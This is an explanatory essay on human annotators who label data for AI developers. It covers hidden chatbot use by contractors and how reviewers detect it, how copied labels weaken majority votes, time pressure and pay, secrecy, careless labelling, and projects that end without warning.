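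Nobody knows how many annotators now use language models to do their tasks, because any count misses the workers who hide it best. In a small 2023 study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. Using recorded keystrokes and a program trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot, so the rate for other tasks may have been quite different. Models and vendors' rules have also changed since then.

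Vendors now forbid contractors from using language models to complete projects. Mercor told Cox that its contracts ban this, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. Reviewers who check other contractors' work may not use AI either, even for grammar or translation. They also may not use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable.

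Reviewers look for repeated words, too many dashes and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They may not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would help cheaters avoid detection.

This kind of judgement will catch some honest people. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors secretly use AI, and reviewers suspect 60% of those and 5% of the rest. They will suspect 60 contractors who use AI and 45 who don't, so 43% of the suspects will be innocent. A judge's rejections are unreliable for the same reason when a model rarely errs. An honest contractor who is suspected for using dashes can't correct the mistake without knowing that the dashes were the reason.

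#### Help and substitution

OpenAI trained CriticGPT to help annotators find errors, yet people working on its models can lose their jobs for asking a chatbot for help. Annotation companies themselves use AI freely. Mercor uses it to interview applicants and says it spends three times as much on running models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

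The rules are less contradictory than they look, because a developer that designs the model assistance knows which model annotators used and on which items. It can record each annotator's verdict before showing the model's advice, store that advice with the final label, and use gold labels to test whether annotator and model together do better than either alone. It can also withdraw the assistance if annotators simply copy it.

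When a contractor secretly uses AI, the developer records a model's output as a person's opinion. The developer doesn't know which model produced it, and that model may be the one being trained. The developer has also paid a professional's rate for something it could have produced itself far more cheaply.

Annotators who secretly use a chatbot can do harm even if it is more accurate than each of them. Suppose three annotators each choose the better answer 80% of the time, independently, and the developer follows the majority. The majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all three instead copy a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, the majority will be right only 85% of the time.

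| Who secretly copies the chatbot | Average agreement between pairs of annotators | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 68% | 89.6% |
| Two of the three | 81% | 85% |
| All three | 100% | 85% |

When two of three annotators copy their labels from the same chatbot, each copied label is more accurate than the one it replaced, but the majority label becomes less accurate. The two identical votes always win, so the third annotator can no longer correct the chatbot's mistakes. Agreement also rises, so a developer who tracked only agreement would conclude that its annotators had improved.

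When annotators use chatbots to do their work, the harm depends on the task. One retail expert told Dzieza that she had asked chatbots how to make her prompts too hard for the model, then had another chatbot make the text sound more human. A problem the model can't solve can still be a good training task even if a chatbot came up with it, as long as it is realistic and the rubric is right. But if a chatbot also wrote the rubric, the grading would include that chatbot's blind spots. And if the task is to say which answer a person would prefer, a chatbot's choice doesn't give the developer the human judgment it is paying for.

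A complete ban is therefore easy to defend for preference questions, and easier to enforce than a rule that allows grammar checks but not borrowed opinions. On questions of fact, however, it denies people reviewing long or technical answers the kind of help that let reviewers find many more errors in OpenAI's experiments with summaries and code. It also prevents people who write well only in another language from using a translator. Developers could avoid much of this loss by supplying approved tools and recording what the tools do.

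### How working conditions affect labels

Contractors often turn to AI because they are short of time. The retail expert's target fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. Nearly every Mercor worker who spoke to Dzieza said that demands grew while time and pay shrank. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on US data workers, also covers time pressure, unclear measures of performance and inadequate training.

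Some of these cuts may be reasonable, since people get faster with practice. But by Lijo's formula for the time needed to find an error, an annotator who would find 86% of the errors in a piece of work in eight hours would find only about 58% in three and a half.

Time targets can also make hourly pay work like pay per task. Mercor tracks contractors' computers with software called Insightful and can deduct time that it classes as unproductive. Vendors say such software records hours accurately and prevents cheating. One television writer, Chris, feared dismissal for being slow, so he turned the clock off and finished tasks for free. At $45 an hour, a task with a target of three and a half hours pays $157.50, which is less than $20 an hour for someone who spends the original eight hours on it.

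The most careful people therefore lose most, and the records become misleading. A vendor that sees contractors finishing in three and a half hours may conclude that the target is fair and reduce it again. Contractors also compete for a limited supply of tasks. On one project, they dropped whatever they were doing as soon as new tasks appeared and worked as fast as they could until none were left. This competition rewards speed when annotators should be looking for subtle mistakes.

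Secrecy makes it harder for annotators to judge answers well. Contractors usually know the customer only as "the client" and often don't know what their labels are for. Someone rating medical answers needs to know whether patients or physicians will read them, because the two need different amounts of detail. Workers also can't describe their projects to later employers, so excellent annotators have trouble proving their skill. Developers have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, since the tasks reveal where their models are weak, but they could explain a label's purpose without naming the product.

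#### Careless and hostile labels

People who feel badly treated may stop trying. A contractor who has worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one, and doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

The earlier arithmetic suggests that this is mostly right if few people do it. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time. If 5% of them start choosing at random, accuracy falls to 78.5%, and the developer needs about 11% more comparisons for an equally clear result. If the same 5% always choose the worse answer, accuracy falls to 76% and the developer needs about a third more. Training still moves the model in the right direction. The harm could be much greater where only one person writes the rubric or reviews a rare subject, because there are no other labels to outweigh theirs.

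#### Projects that end without warning

Projects often stop because developers change what they want. A developer may decide that it has enough chemistry data, or that it now needs only organic chemists. A senior employee at one data company told Dzieza that developers tell vendors little, so vendors can tell their workers little. A screenwriter whose essay Longreads excerpted was hired for and fired from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

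Each closure wastes what the annotators have learned about the standard. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged videos for Meta. It then invited thousands of them to do the same job on a renamed project for $16 an hour instead of $21. The new project had no team leaders, and Mercor had removed the help channels and blocked direct messages. Workers didn't know whether they had to repeat their assessments or whom to ask.

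In 2020, by contrast, OpenAI's summarisation team let its annotators ask questions in a shared chat room and regularly commented on their work. No study has compared these two ways of managing annotators on the same task, but annotators who can't reach their managers can't learn a standard from them.

Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that contract work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. In reply to the screenwriter's essay excerpted by Longreads, the company said it tries to give as much notice as possible. These replies explain why a project may close early, but not why workers on the project that replaced it had nobody to answer their questions.
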